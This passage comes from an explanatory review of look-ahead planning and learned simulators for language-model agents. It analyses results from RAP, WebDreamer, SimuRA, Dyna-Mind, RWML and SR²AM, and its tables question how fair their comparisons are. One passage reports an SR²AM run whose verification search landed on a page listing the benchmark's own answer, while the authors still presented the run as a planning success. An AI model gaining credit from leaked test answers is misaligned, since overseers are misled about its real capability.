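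Suppose that a red, a blue and an orange block are on the table, and the goal is to have orange on red and red on blue. Putting orange on red first meets one condition, but the planner then has to undo it before it can move red. After five iterations, say, the search has tried picking up orange three times, with a Q of 0.5, and red and blue once each, with Qs of 0.3 and 0.1. With w set to 1, orange scores 1.23, red 1.57 and blue 1.37, so the search follows red. Red can now go back on the table, onto blue or onto orange, and the model predicts the result of each move. The search continues from the most promising result, red on blue, by picking up orange and stacking it on red. The predicted state meets both conditions, so the search passes the large reward back to every move on the path. After the last iteration, RAP outputs the path with the highest reward.

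The table gives the percentage of problems solved, by the minimum number of moves each problem needs.

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| LLaMA-33B, ten plans, any one correct | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50 | 63 | 40 |
| RAP with LLaMA-33B, 10 iterations | 100 | 86 | 26 |
| RAP with LLaMA-33B, 20 iterations | 100 | 88 | 42 |

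Drawing ten plans at random barely helped, so extra attempts clearly don't explain the gain. Hao and colleagues attribute it partly to tracking the state, which prevents illegal moves, and partly to backtracking when the first idea fails. They also score each move as the start of a new problem, so the last few moves look like easy puzzles.

But RAP was given a list of legal moves and a direct comparison with the goal, which the chain-of-thought baseline lacked. By the researchers' estimate, a six-move problem has up to 5<sup>6</sup>, or 15,625, possible sequences. A conventional program that knew the rules could check them all in moments. The experiment is good evidence that search can help a weak model succeed when it is given the rules and a test of success, but much weaker evidence that search helps when the model has to work out for itself what is possible and whether it has succeeded.

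Their test on grade-school math problems has a better baseline. A state is the set of quantities worked out so far, and an action is a sub-question. Chain of thought solved 29.4 percent of the problems, and self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from ten chains, solved 46.8 percent. RAP with ten iterations reached 48.6 percent, or 51.6 when it also combined answers from different iterations. Voting without planning therefore achieved 17.4 of the 22.2 points that RAP gained over chain of thought. The remaining advantage might disappear if both methods used equal compute, because a RAP iteration tries several sub-questions and answers each of them several times, which uses more compute than one chain. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, RAP with 20 iterations reached 94.2 percent, against 89.8 for self-consistency with 20 samples.

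These results are now mainly of historical interest. Even in 2023, a stronger model removed much of the advantage. Weighted by the number of problems in each group, GPT-4 solved about 48 percent overall, against 64 percent for RAP with 20 iterations, and the two were almost level on six-move problems. Reasoning models can now do much of what RAP added, because they can track the position of each block, notice an illegal move and start over within one chain of thought. RAP's gains over a baseline that scored zero on six-move problems are therefore weak evidence of how much look-ahead would help reasoning models.

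Hao and colleagues also found that a better model benefited. On a larger set of 602 problems, RAP raised Llama-2 70B's success rate from 5 to 51 percent in the harder of two settings, although it solved only 9 percent of the problems that needed twelve moves. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) later ran RAP on Blocksworld with Claude models, using a prompted evaluator because the Claude interface doesn't provide the log probabilities RAP normally uses. The experiment was designed to make the search more efficient and used only ten problems, so it doesn't show how much RAP helps a newer model.

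### Moving look-ahead to the web

A bad plan in Blocksworld does no harm until someone carries it out, but on the web even exploring takes time and can do damage. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, give the example of an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable flight ticket.

Gu and colleagues measured how much time simulation saves over exploring with real clicks on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted copies of a shopping site, a forum and a classified ads site. A reactive agent took 68 to 88 seconds per task, depending on the site. An agent that searched with real clicks took 749 to 972 seconds, and WebDreamer, which simulates the clicks instead, took 179 to 234. They couldn't run the clicking agent on live websites, which an agent can't reset. Simulation could therefore be worth using even if it led to slightly worse choices than real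 exploration.

Chae and colleagues first measured how much perfect predictions would help a model choose actions. They gave GPT-4o a web page, a goal and ten possible actions, one of which a human had chosen. It picked that action 53 percent of the time. When they also showed it the actual page that each action led to, it picked correctly 73 percent of the time. But GPT-4o and three other models of that time were poor at predicting the next page themselves. When asked to choose the true next page from two similar ones, they were right 55 percent of the time on average, barely better than guessing.

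Chae and colleagues therefore trained the simulator but not the model that proposes actions. They collected about 14,000 steps from an agent working on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites, and fine-tuned the small model Llama-3.1-8B to describe how each action changes the page. A second fine-tuned copy estimated how close each predicted page was to completing the task. GPT-4o proposed several actions, and the agent took the one whose predicted page scored highest. This raised the agent's success rate from 12.8 to 16.6 percent.

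Other kinds of scaffolding could achieve much more. SteP, which gave GPT-4 task procedures written by people, had already reached 35.8 percent on WebArena without look-ahead. The gain from the trained simulator also shrank on tasks less like its training data. Chae and colleagues added the simulator to an existing agent based on GPT-3.5 and tested it on Mind2Web, a benchmark of recorded tasks from 137 websites. Success rose from 15.3 to 25.4 percent on new tasks, from 6.2 to 8.5 percent on new websites, and from 9.5 to 10.1 percent in new subject areas. They describe this as strong generalization, but the gain in new subject areas was only 0.6 percentage points.

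The basic version of WebDreamer uses only prompting, with GPT-4o in all three roles. On VisualWebArena it solved 23.6 percent of tasks (23.2 in another of the paper's tables), compared with 17.6 for the reactive agent and 26.2 for the search with real clicks. It also beat the reactive agent on two benchmarks that use live websites.

*SimuRA* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier design from the group whose later system decides at each turn whether to plan. It splits the agent into five prompted modules. An encoder summarises the current page in words, and a policy proposes intentions, such as narrowing a search to direct flights. A world model predicts the next summary for each intention, a critic scores each prediction, and an actor turns the highest-scoring intention into a click or typed text. The main comparison used a version that kept the encoder and actor but had the planner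 commit to the policy's first proposal.

Deng and colleagues' most striking result comes from FlightQA, a set of 90 requests for a flight that meets between three and eight conditions. Because prices and timetables change constantly, there is no fixed answer key, so GPT-4o judges whether the agent's answer follows from the pages it visited and meets the conditions as far as the search results allow. By this measure, look-ahead raised success from 14.4 to 32.2 percent. They also report a rise from 0 percent, the score of an existing open-source agent, BrowsingAgent. But that agent failed on 93 percent of the tasks because of errors in carrying out actions, so this comparison overstates the benefit of simulation.

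The table compares each system with its closest version that lacks look-ahead. FanOutQA questions require facts about several things, often from several websites.

| System | Benchmark | Action-choosing model | Tasks | Success without look-ahead (%) | Success with look-ahead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent of Chae and colleagues | WebArena | GPT-4o | 812 | 12.8 | 16.6 |
| Agent of Chae and colleagues | WebArena | GPT-4o-mini | 812 | 9.4 | 13.5 |
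| WebDreamer | VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | 233 | 17.6 | 23.6 |
| WebDreamer | Online-Mind2Web | GPT-4o | 100 | 26.0 | 37.0 |
| WebDreamer | Mind2Web-Live | GPT-4o | 104 | 20.2 | 25.0 |
| SimuRA | FlightQA | GPT-4o | 90 | 14.4 | 32.2 |
| SimuRA | FanOutQA | GPT-4o | 100 | 20.2 | 29.8 |
| SimuRA | WebArena | GPT-4o | 100 | 19.0 | 23.0 |

Scores are higher with look-ahead in every row, which would be unlikely if it had no effect. Some of the gains are small, though. The gain on Mind2Web-Live is five tasks, and SimuRA's gain on WebArena is four. The 29.8 percent on FanOutQA includes credit for partly correct answers. SimuRA got four answers entirely right with look-ahead and three without it.

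### Unequal computation

None of these comparisons gave the two methods the same amount of computation. The difference is largest in SimuRA, where at each step the planner generates 20 proposals, groups them into distinct actions, predicts the result of each action and has a critic score each prediction 20 times. If the proposals reduce to four distinct actions, a step takes 104 model calls (20 proposals, 4 predictions and 80 scorings), compared with one for the baseline planner.

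Chae and colleagues' agent is more economical. With five candidate actions, it would make 15 model calls per step instead of one, but ten of them would go to an eight-billion-parameter model that is much cheaper to run than GPT-4o. WebDreamer must predict and score the outcome of each candidate that passes its filter at least once, and more often when it averages over several simulations. WebDreamer took two to three times as long per task as the reactive agent.

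A baseline could use such a budget to write a longer chain of thought, vote among 20 proposals, or score the proposals directly without predicting anything. It could also take more actions, though some evidence suggests this helps little. Chae and colleagues list a score of 13.1 percent on WebArena for a plain GPT-4o agent allowed 30 actions per task, hardly better than the 12.8 percent their own agent scored with five actions and no look-ahead.

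### Prediction or a wider choice

An agent that samples several actions and picks the best may do better than one that takes the first, even if it never predicts a result. Two of the web studies tested for this with an ablation that kept the candidate actions and the scorer but removed the predictions. The full agent's only extra computation is for the predictions, so this comparison is much fairer than the main one.

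In a test by Chae and colleagues on 200 WebArena tasks, with GPT-4o-mini choosing the actions, the full system solved 44 tasks (22.0 percent) and the version without predictions solved 36 (18.0 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. With a prompted GPT-4o-mini in place of the trained simulator, the system solved 17.5 percent, so untrained simulation was no better than none. With a simulator trained to write out the whole next page, it solved only 14.5 percent.

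Another of their experiments suggests that choosing among several actions matters a great deal. On WebArena's map tasks, the agent solved 11.6 percent without simulation. When it proposed one action and could revise it after seeing the simulated result, it solved 13.4 percent. When it sampled several actions and chose among them using their simulated results, it solved 22.3 percent. Simulating a single action thus added less than two percentage points, although this may be because the model is bad at revising its own proposals.

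Gu and colleagues report clearer evidence that prediction helps. On VisualWebArena's shopping tasks, scoring candidate actions without simulating them worked only slightly better than the reactive agent and much worse than the full WebDreamer. Their comparison of simulators is more informative. With the small open model Qwen2-VL-7B predicting the pages, WebDreamer scored 17.2 percent on VisualWebArena, 31.0 on Online-Mind2Web and 19.2 on Mind2Web-Live. After they fine-tuned that model on 3.1 million examples of what happens after an action on a web page, the scores rose to 21.9, 35.0 and 24.0.

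The fine-tuned simulator provides the best evidence in the three web studies that the content of the predictions matters. Fine-tuning taught it only how pages respond and didn't make it larger, so its improvement can't be explained by a capable model getting another chance to think about the task, as the gains from GPT-4o's simulations could be. Still, the untrained version added 5 points on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 11 for GPT-4o's simulations, which suggests that part of the benefit there came from having several candidates and a scorer. Later projects have taken training further. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) credits both web agents as pioneers and describes WebWorld as the first simulator trained at scale on the open web.

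SimuRA has no such ablation, but it does report how runs ended. Without look-ahead, the agent answered 15 of the 90 FlightQA questions, 13 of them correctly. With look-ahead, it answered 35, 29 of them correctly. The answers were about equally reliable, so the gain came from finishing more often. The share of runs that ended because the agent kept repeating an action fell from 44 to 19 percent. The agent could have escaped these loops by predicting that another click on the same button would change nothing, or by drawing 20 proposals and picking a different one, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

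All three web agents also looked just one step ahead in their main experiments. When Gu and colleagues tried two and three steps on Online-Mind2Web, the advantage shrank. In longer simulations, the model tended to propose whatever action would help next, even if the predicted page didn't offer it, so every path began to look promising. The theoretical case for a large gain relies on chaining predictions into sequences that nobody has tried, and these agents did very little of that. In the trip example, simulating one step might reveal that the next click buys a non-refundable ticket, but predicting the missed train would take several more steps.

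### Reasoning models and newer versions

Almost all of these baselines used models that answer after a short chain of thought. The exception is a February 2025 test in which Deng and colleagues used OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini as the planner in the version of SimuRA without look-ahead. On FlightQA, o1 scored 1.1 percent and o3-mini 3.3 percent. On the project's web page, *SiRA* (the system's new name), Deng, Hou and colleagues conclude that "scaling internal compute does not substitute for explicit simulation".

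The result doesn't support such a general conclusion. GPT-4o scored 14.4 percent in the same role, so o1 and o3-mini did worse than a model that reasons less. If extra reasoning had merely failed to replace simulation, their scores should have stayed near 14 percent. Something else probably went wrong, such as a mismatch between the prompts and the new models. Together, the two models returned five answers in 180 attempts, and most of their other runs ended in repeated actions or at the limit of 30 actions. Deng and colleagues also didn't report results for either model with look-ahead, which would have shown whether simulation fixed the problem.

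Prompted systems can be fragile in this way even between versions of one model. Deng and colleagues noticed that SimuRA with look-ahead did worse on FanOutQA with newer releases of GPT-4o, and they ran that experiment on the May 2024 version. They suspect that further training changed how the model responds to the same prompts.

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026) tested newer models with a different kind of simulator, an exact copy of their environment where they could try actions. Most did worse on average with the copy than without it, except for models in the GPT-5 family. Since the copy was exact, bad predictions can't explain the worse results.

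## Experiments that train language models to simulate

WebDreamer and SimuRA make extra calls to a model without changing it. Training changes the model so that it predicts results within its chain of thought, or acts better without writing out a prediction. This removes much of the computation needed to look ahead when choosing an action. It also makes the cause of an improvement harder to identify, because training changes many things in a model besides its predictions.

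### Two training routes

Supervised learning trains the model on finished examples, making each of their tokens more likely. An example for the trip might read: "If I book flight A, I land at 23:40 and probably miss the train. If I book flight B, I catch it. Book B." After enough examples, the model writes similar text about new trips. But it learns only to resemble the examples, so it can write predictions that sound right but are false.

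The other route is reinforcement learning. The experiments below mostly use a method called GRPO, in which the model attempts the same task several times and training strengthens the better attempts. The advantage of attempt i, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

A<sub>i</sub> = (R<sub>i</sub> − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R),

where R is the reward. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 while the others earn 0, each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

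The choice of reward matters a great deal because rewarding task success strengthens whatever text came before a success, including any false predictions. A reward for accurate prediction is instead based on comparing the predicted state with what the environment did.

### Learning from the results of untaken actions

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that start from recordings of experts at work. At each recorded step, the model proposes other actions and the environment returns their results. One method trains the model to predict those results and then to copy the expert. Another shows the model the real results, has it explain why the expert's action was better, and then trains it on the explanations.

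Across eight environments and three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, both methods beat plain copying every time, by 0.6 to 18.4 points. The largest gain was in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where training Llama-3.2-3B to predict results raised its score from 41.8 to 60.2 percent.

An agent trained by the first method doesn't have to predict anything when it acts, so its gains come from training rather than look-ahead. The comparison with longer reasoning was also weak. When Zhang and colleagues forced a Llama-3.1-8B trained by imitation to think at length, its success rate on WebShop fell from 47.3 percent to zero, but this mostly shows that the model hadn't been trained to think at length.

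### Dyna-Mind

*Dyna-Mind* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to look ahead in its own reasoning. In the first stage, one model tries 16 or 24 short sequences of actions in the environment at each step, and another scores where they lead. A third combines the attempts into a single piece of reasoning that ends in the best action. The future states described in this reasoning are correct because they come from the environment. Yu and colleagues then train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write such reasoning from the current state without first trying actions in the environment.

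Yu and colleagues tested the method on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes without getting them stuck, and ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. They mainly compared a model trained on real search with one trained on the ordinary chain of thought of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Each was trained on about 200 tasks, drawn only from those that every teacher had solved. On Sokoban, the two models scored about the same, at 71.9 and 72.5 percent. On ALFWorld, the model trained on real search scored 78.9 percent and the other scored 59.4 percent. The model trained on real search also wrote about a twelfth as many tokens per turn.

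The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes its reasoning, the environment runs the resulting plan, and the model revises its reasoning using the real results. Training then reinforces successful revisions as though the model had written them without seeing those results. This alternates with ordinary practice. The method raised success over ordinary GRPO from 79.1 to 82.5 percent on Sokoban and from 87.0 to 92.5 percent on ALFWorld. On AndroidWorld, where a 32-billion-parameter version operated a phone, success rose from 35.3 to 40.7 percent on familiar types of task and from 20.3 to 22.9 percent on new ones. The comparison isn't quite even, because running each plan gives the model extra experience of the environment.

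Yu and colleagues also had a separate language model grade the predicted states from 0 to 1, which makes it possible to check whether better prediction explains the better results.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Sokoban success (%) | Sokoban prediction score | ALFWorld success (%) | ALFWorld prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8 | 0.21 | 35.4 | 0.18 |
| Trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 72.5 | 0.61 | 59.4 | 0.34 |
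| Trained on real search (first stage) | 71.9 | 0.62 | 78.9 | 0.37 |
| First stage, then ordinary GRPO | 79.1 | 0.62 | 87.0 | 0.38 |
| First stage, then second stage | 82.5 | 0.67 | 92.5 | 0.43 |

On ALFWorld, replacing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with reasoning from real search raised success by 19.5 points but the prediction score by only 0.03. Better prediction is unlikely to explain so large a gain. More likely, the search found better actions, and the model learned to copy them and to compare several options. Yu and colleagues point out that runs with better predictions succeed more often, but this would also happen if easy tasks were easier both to predict and to complete. The second stage provides somewhat better evidence that prediction helps, since the prediction score rose by 0.05 on both tasks and success also rose.

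### Rewarding accurate prediction

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) comes closer to isolating prediction, because nothing else earns a reward in its main stage. The method, RWML, first lets the model explore and records each state, action and real next state. In training, the model receives a state and an action, reasons about them, and writes a predicted next state ŝ. A separate embedding model converts the predicted text and the real text s into lists of numbers, E(ŝ) and E(s), which point in similar directions when the meanings are similar. The reward is

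1 if 1 − cos(E(ŝ), E(s)) < τ, and 0 otherwise.

The threshold τ is 0.2 for ALFWorld, so a prediction can earn the reward without matching the real wording. In the other benchmark, τ²-Bench, the agent handles customer service requests by talking to a simulated customer and calling tools. The threshold is looser for predictions of the customer's replies, and predicted tool outputs are graded by word overlap.

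The models learned to predict. Two annotators, who didn't know which model had written each prediction, checked whether it contained everything critical to the task. The share that passed rose from 11 to 67 percent on ALFWorld and from 13 to 61 percent on τ²-Bench.

The table gives task success, averaged over three runs. The ALFWorld agent is Qwen2.5-7B and the τ²-Bench agent is Qwen3-8B.

| Training | ALFWorld (%) | τ²-Bench (%) |
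|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Reward for correct format only | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Supervised next-state prediction | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Reward for task success | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Supervised prediction, then reward for task success | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| RWML, then reward for task success | 87.9 | 43.7 |
| Copying an expert | 82.5 | 43.7 |
| Supervised prediction, then copying an expert | 83.1 | 43.3 |

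The format-only version barely improved, even though it used the same data and amount of training as RWML. This is good evidence that learning to predict can itself make an agent act better. However, part of RWML's improvement may come from learning which tool calls the system accepts, which is simpler than foresight. The agent did learn this, as its share of invalid calls on τ²-Bench fell from 24.9 to 8.8 percent.

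RWML's advantage is smaller once the agent also practises the task itself. It falls from 19.6 points to 6.9 on ALFWorld, and from 6.9 to 5.7 on τ²-Bench. The remaining gains are larger than the spread of about two points between runs. However, the RWML agents had an additional stage of training, and the baseline did not get the same amount of extra practice on the tasks.

Supervised next-state prediction performed poorly on its own. It rewards exact wording, and the recorded transitions contain no reasoning to copy, so the model practised answering without any. It also did little for agents trained to imitate an expert, adding 0.6 points on ALFWorld and losing 0.4 on τ²-Bench. This experiment reproduced the prediction method of Zhang and colleagues, who had found a gain of 4.7 points on familiar ALFWorld tasks with the same model. The imitation baseline in the reproduction was stronger than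 theirs, which left less room for improvement.

All these agents use small models. RWML followed by practice scored 46.0 percent on τ²-Bench with the official simulated customer, while GPT-5 scored 80.3 percent with prompting alone. On Terminal-Bench, a harder set of programming tasks, RWML raised Qwen3-8B's score from 3.1 to 5.6 percent.

### SR²AM

RWML trains its agents to predict in a separate exercise, and the agents then reason freely when they act. SR²AM, the system Deng and colleagues trained their configurator for, writes out its predictions while it works. One language model produces the free-form reasoning, the configurator's decisions and the plans in a single chain of thought.

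On each turn, the model reasons freely about the question and the latest tool result. It then writes a plan of one or more actions with their expected outcomes, or writes "Plan: None" to skip planning. Finally, it calls a tool (a search engine, a web browser or a Python program) or gives its answer.

The "expected outcomes" in the main version's training data may partly reflect hindsight, because the language model that added plans to DeepSeek-V3.2's successful runs read each complete run. A 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was trained on 10,787 of these runs, then went through 200 steps of reinforcement learning. A correct answer received a reward of 1 if it was in the required format and 0.8 if it wasn't, while a wrong answer received at most 0.2. The reward did not depend on whether expected outcomes came true, and Deng and colleagues did not measure how often they did.

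The finished system also plans only a short way ahead. Reinforcement learning raised the share of turns with a plan of two or more steps from 5.3 to 14.9 percent. The model made no plan on 13.6 percent of turns and planned a single step on the rest. Deng and colleagues had shortened the training plans for web questions to at most two steps because web results are uncertain.

The 30B SR²AM model averaged 71.3 percent across 11 benchmarks in mathematics, science, data tables and web research. MiroThinker-v1.5-30B, an agent of the same size that reasons without a fixed structure, averaged 74.2 percent but used 11,295 reasoning tokens per question, against SR²AM's 5,518. SR²AM scored higher on five of the benchmarks, and about half of its overall deficit came from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, where it scored 22.5 percent against MiroThinker's 38.6. The two agents differ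 in training data and methods as well as in how they plan, so this comparison can't show what simulation contributed.

### The ablation

In the ablation, Deng and colleagues removed one part of the training data at a time and repeated the supervised stage. They ran each version of the model three times on 330 questions, 30 drawn from each benchmark. Pass@1 is the average success rate, and Pass@3 is the share of questions solved at least once in three runs.

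| Version of the 30B model | Reasoning tokens | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, supervised stage only | 4,925 | 66.6 | 79.4 |
| Without free-form reasoning | 1,188 | 46.8 | 66.1 |
| Without the simulated-state structure | 4,602 | 65.2 | 78.5 |
| Without the option to skip planning | 5,451 | 65.2 | 78.8 |
| Without shortened plans for web questions | 4,829 | 65.3 | 77.3 |
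| Teacher's ordinary chain of thought | 3,844 | 65.3 | 78.5 |
| Full system after reinforcement learning | 5,414 | 72.8 | 82.4 |

Free-form reasoning clearly matters, since removing it lowered performance by 19.8 points. Some of the loss may come from thinking less, because the version without free-form reasoning used only a quarter of the tokens. But explicit plans with predicted states evidently did not replace ordinary reasoning.

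Removing the simulated-state structure lowered the score by 1.4 percentage points, or about 14 correct answers in 990 runs. If all 990 runs were independent, a score of 66.6 percent would have a standard error of √(0.666 × 0.334 / 990), or 1.5 points. The difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 2.1 points, and a 95 percent interval for the gain from the structure would run from −2.8 to +5.6 points.

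That estimate is rough, because each question appears three times and both versions presumably answered the same questions. A more favourable calculation considers only luck between runs on these particular questions. The Pass@1 and Pass@3 figures together imply that the full system was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on between 19 and 38 percent of the questions. If only those questions contribute noise, the standard error of the difference is between 1.1 and 1.6 points. Even at the lower figure, the gap would have to exceed about 2.2 points to stand out, so 1.4 points can't be distinguished from noise. Reliably detecting a true gain of 1.4 points would take roughly five to ten times as many runs.

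The other small gaps don't strengthen the case much. The full system scored 66.6, compared with 65.2 without skipping, 65.3 without shortened plans, and 65.3 for the teacher's ordinary chain of thought. Deng and colleagues conclude that each component contributes. But all these comparisons use the same score for the full system, so if chance raised it slightly, every component would appear useful.

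The ablation is also a narrow test of simulation because the unstructured text that replaced the sequence of states, actions and outcomes can still contain predictions. Even a larger gap might have shown only that the format helps.

### The comparison after reinforcement learning

An earlier SR²AM with 8 billion parameters has a much clearer lead. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 56.2 percent, compared with 47.6 percent for Qwen3-8B trained with the same reinforcement learning but using an ordinary chain of thought. It also used 34.1 percent fewer reasoning tokens. The 8.6-point gap is too large to dismiss as noise on a test of this size.

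But SR²AM, unlike Qwen3-8B, had first learned from 4,845 successful runs by a system of separately prompted modules, powered mainly by OpenAI's o4-mini. Besides plans and decisions about when to plan, those runs contained summaries, criticism of earlier plans, and examples of o4-mini's skill at choosing actions. Qwen3-8B also reached its limit on generated text in up to 22.4 percent of runs, so it might have done better with a larger limit. The result shows that SR²AM's whole design, including its initial supervised training, worked better than reinforcement learning alone under these conditions, but not how much of the lead came from predicted states.

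In another experiment, which controls for the supervised start, Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on either structured examples or comparison examples, with o4-mini as the teacher for both. They used training sets of 800 to 3,200 examples. At every size, the model trained on structured examples scored higher, by 1.2 to 3.5 points averaged over six runs on 300 questions. This is better evidence for the design than the 30B ablation, but it still tests the modules together. Another weakness is that GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning in the comparison examples afterwards, by guessing why o4-mini had taken each action.

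Individual runs suggest that more planning can help or hurt. One question was how many nonindigenous crocodiles people had found in Florida from 2000 through 2020. Two 30B versions without reinforcement learning added up the database records and answered seven. The version with reinforcement learning planned a further check and gave the correct answer, six. That check led the agent to a web page that listed the benchmark's own answer, though Deng and colleagues present the run as a success of anticipatory planning. On a question about a Gaulish name, the same version found the right answer in its first search but kept planning checks. It failed in all three runs, while the other two versions succeeded in all three.

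### Efficiency

The 30B ablation suggests that simulation is not the source of SR²AM's token savings. The simulated-state structure increased reasoning tokens by about 7 percent, while the option to skip planning reduced them by about 10 percent. The full system used 28 percent more tokens than the same model trained on the teacher's ordinary chain of thought, with no clear gain in accuracy.

SR²AM uses fewer reasoning tokens than MiroThinker, and much of that reduction may come from copying the relatively short reasoning of its teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2. With the same tools as SR²AM, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 73.2 percent using only 3,012 reasoning tokens per question, although it is a far larger model and each token takes more compute to produce. The counts also leave out actions and tool outputs, so an agent that reasons briefly but searches often may still be expensive to run.

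The 8B results support the design more strongly. During reinforcement learning, SR²AM kept improving with fewer tokens, while the rival's reasoning grew longer and its accuracy peaked halfway through. Training a model to organise its reasoning can evidently save computation, even if writing out predicted states adds to it.

### Accuracy

The complete training programme raised accuracy on the full benchmarks from 53.1 percent, for the 30B base model with the same tools, to 71.3 percent for SR²AM. But on the 330 questions, copying the teacher's ordinary reasoning was enough to reach 65.3 percent, and reinforcement learning added 6.2 points to the full system. The simulated-state structure may have added a few points or none. The ablation's interval is wide, but it still makes a gain of much more than five points unlikely at the supervised stage.

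Explicit predictions could contribute more after reinforcement learning, if they give the model a better starting point for that training. Testing this would require giving the 30B model trained on ordinary chain of thought the same 200 steps of reinforcement learning, then comparing it with SR²AM at the same token budget. Deng and colleagues don't report that experiment.

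## Tests of simulator accuracy and of how agents use simulators

The small gain from SR²AM's predicted states could mean that the predictions were poor or that the model made little use of good ones. Researchers can separate these explanations by comparing a simulator's predictions with what the environment does and by giving an agent a simulator that is always right.

### How well language models predict the next state

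*From Word to World* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) reports one of the broadest tests of simulator accuracy, in which language models simulated the environments of five benchmarks. Two of these, ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebShop (a simulated shop), were also used in the training experiments above. The other three are SciWorld, a laboratory described in text; TextWorld, a set of puzzles in which the player explores a story; and StableToolBench, in which the model has to write what an online service would return when a program calls it.

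At each step, the model received the real history and the agent's next action. It had to predict the next state and whether the task was complete. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the environment exactly.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | GPT-5, no examples | GPT-5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
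| ALFWorld | 64.7 | 77.0 | 35.1 | 67.1 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld | 56.8 | 73.1 | 13.1 | 49.4 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | 17.7 | 49.1 | 9.2 | 44.3 | 70.6 |
| WebShop | 58.8 | 56.7 | 46.1 | 65.9 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 48.9 |

The prompted models probably know more than these scores suggest. Without examples, GPT-5 did worse on ALFWorld than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, which scored 45.2 percent. Three examples nearly doubled GPT-5's score. They show how ALFWorld words its replies, but can't teach a model much about how a household works. Exact match also penalises harmless differences. On StableToolBench, the fine-tuned model matched the real output exactly only about half the time, but scored 79 percent on a measure of word overlap.

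Fine-tuning on recorded attempts by GPT-4o (40,000 for each of the first three environments and 70,000 for WebShop) made a small model nearly perfect on ALFWorld and SciWorld. But in those two environments, the simulator also received a full description of the starting state, which can include things the agent can't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. In the trip example, this would be like telling the simulator in advance whether flight A will be late. The result therefore shows that the model learned the rules, but not that an agent could have predicted what it would find in the drawer.

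The amount of data needed also differed greatly between environments. Accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 recorded attempts in the three rule-governed environments, but it kept improving up to about 70,000 in WebShop and was still improving at 160,000 in StableToolBench. A model can learn the rule that a closed fridge has to be opened before anything can be taken out, but it can't work out from rules which kettles a shop has in stock.

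### Whole episodes inside the simulator

To test long rollouts, Li and colleagues let an agent complete a whole task inside the fine-tuned simulator and then replayed its actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agent's success rate when it worked directly in the real environment. For example, GPT-5 solved 91.0 percent of ALFWorld tasks directly, and its replayed actions solved 86.7 percent, a ratio of 0.95.

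Averaged over seven agents, the ratio was 0.96 on ALFWorld, 0.91 on SciWorld, 0.92 on TextWorld and 0.67 on WebShop. Accurate single-step predictions therefore hold up over whole episodes when the rules are fixed. On WebShop, 79 percent accuracy per step would leave only about 31 percent of five-step rollouts free of mistakes if errors were independent. Agents still kept about two thirds of their success there, so many of the mistakes must have been harmless.

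Li and colleagues then gave the WebShop simulator real search results to start from, and GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The simulator had evidently learned how the shop works but didn't know what was in its catalogue. This suggests that for many tasks, an agent should look up whatever it safely can and simulate only the rest. An agent booking the trip could search for real flights and simulate the purchase.

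A high ratio shows that the simulator can replace the environment, but not that simulation improves decisions. The averages are all below one, so agents did slightly worse when they acted in the simulator first than when they acted directly in the real environment.

The simulator was also less reliable for agents unlike the one it had learned from. GPT-4o-mini had a ratio of 0.70 on SciWorld, which Li and colleagues attribute to its tendency to take actions that GPT-4o would not have tried. In a smaller experiment, they compared simulators trained on 4,000 attempts by GPT-4o alone with simulators trained on 1,000 attempts by each of four agents. Training on the mixture raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.87 to 0.75. Look-ahead is especially vulnerable to this weakness because it has to predict the results of untried actions.

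### Checking a purchase before making it

One experiment by Li and colleagues resembles the trip example. In WebShop, checking out ends the task and can't be undone. The agent had to simulate the checkout first, and it checked out only if the simulator predicted success. Otherwise it kept shopping.

All seven agents improved at every limit on such checks (2, 4, 10 and 50). With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo rose from 17.7 to 33.3 percent. The stronger agents gained less. GPT-5 went from 51.0 to 53.8 percent at its best setting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 61 to 65 percent. More checks didn't always help, and GPT-4-turbo scored only 25.6 percent with up to 50.

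It isn't clear that predicting the next page produced these gains. The simulator was trained on 70,000 recorded shopping sessions, each labelled with whether the purchase satisfied the benchmark, so it also learned to predict which purchases the benchmark accepts. A model trained only to predict that might have helped just as much, but the experiment didn't include one.

### Training agents on simulated experience

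Li and colleagues also tested whether agents can learn from simulated experience. They recorded 1,000 successful attempts in the real environment and 1,000 in the simulator, and trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on each set. On SciWorld, the agent trained on simulated attempts did as well as the one trained on real attempts, and an agent trained on both did better than either. On WebShop, the simulated attempts were also about as useful as the real ones.

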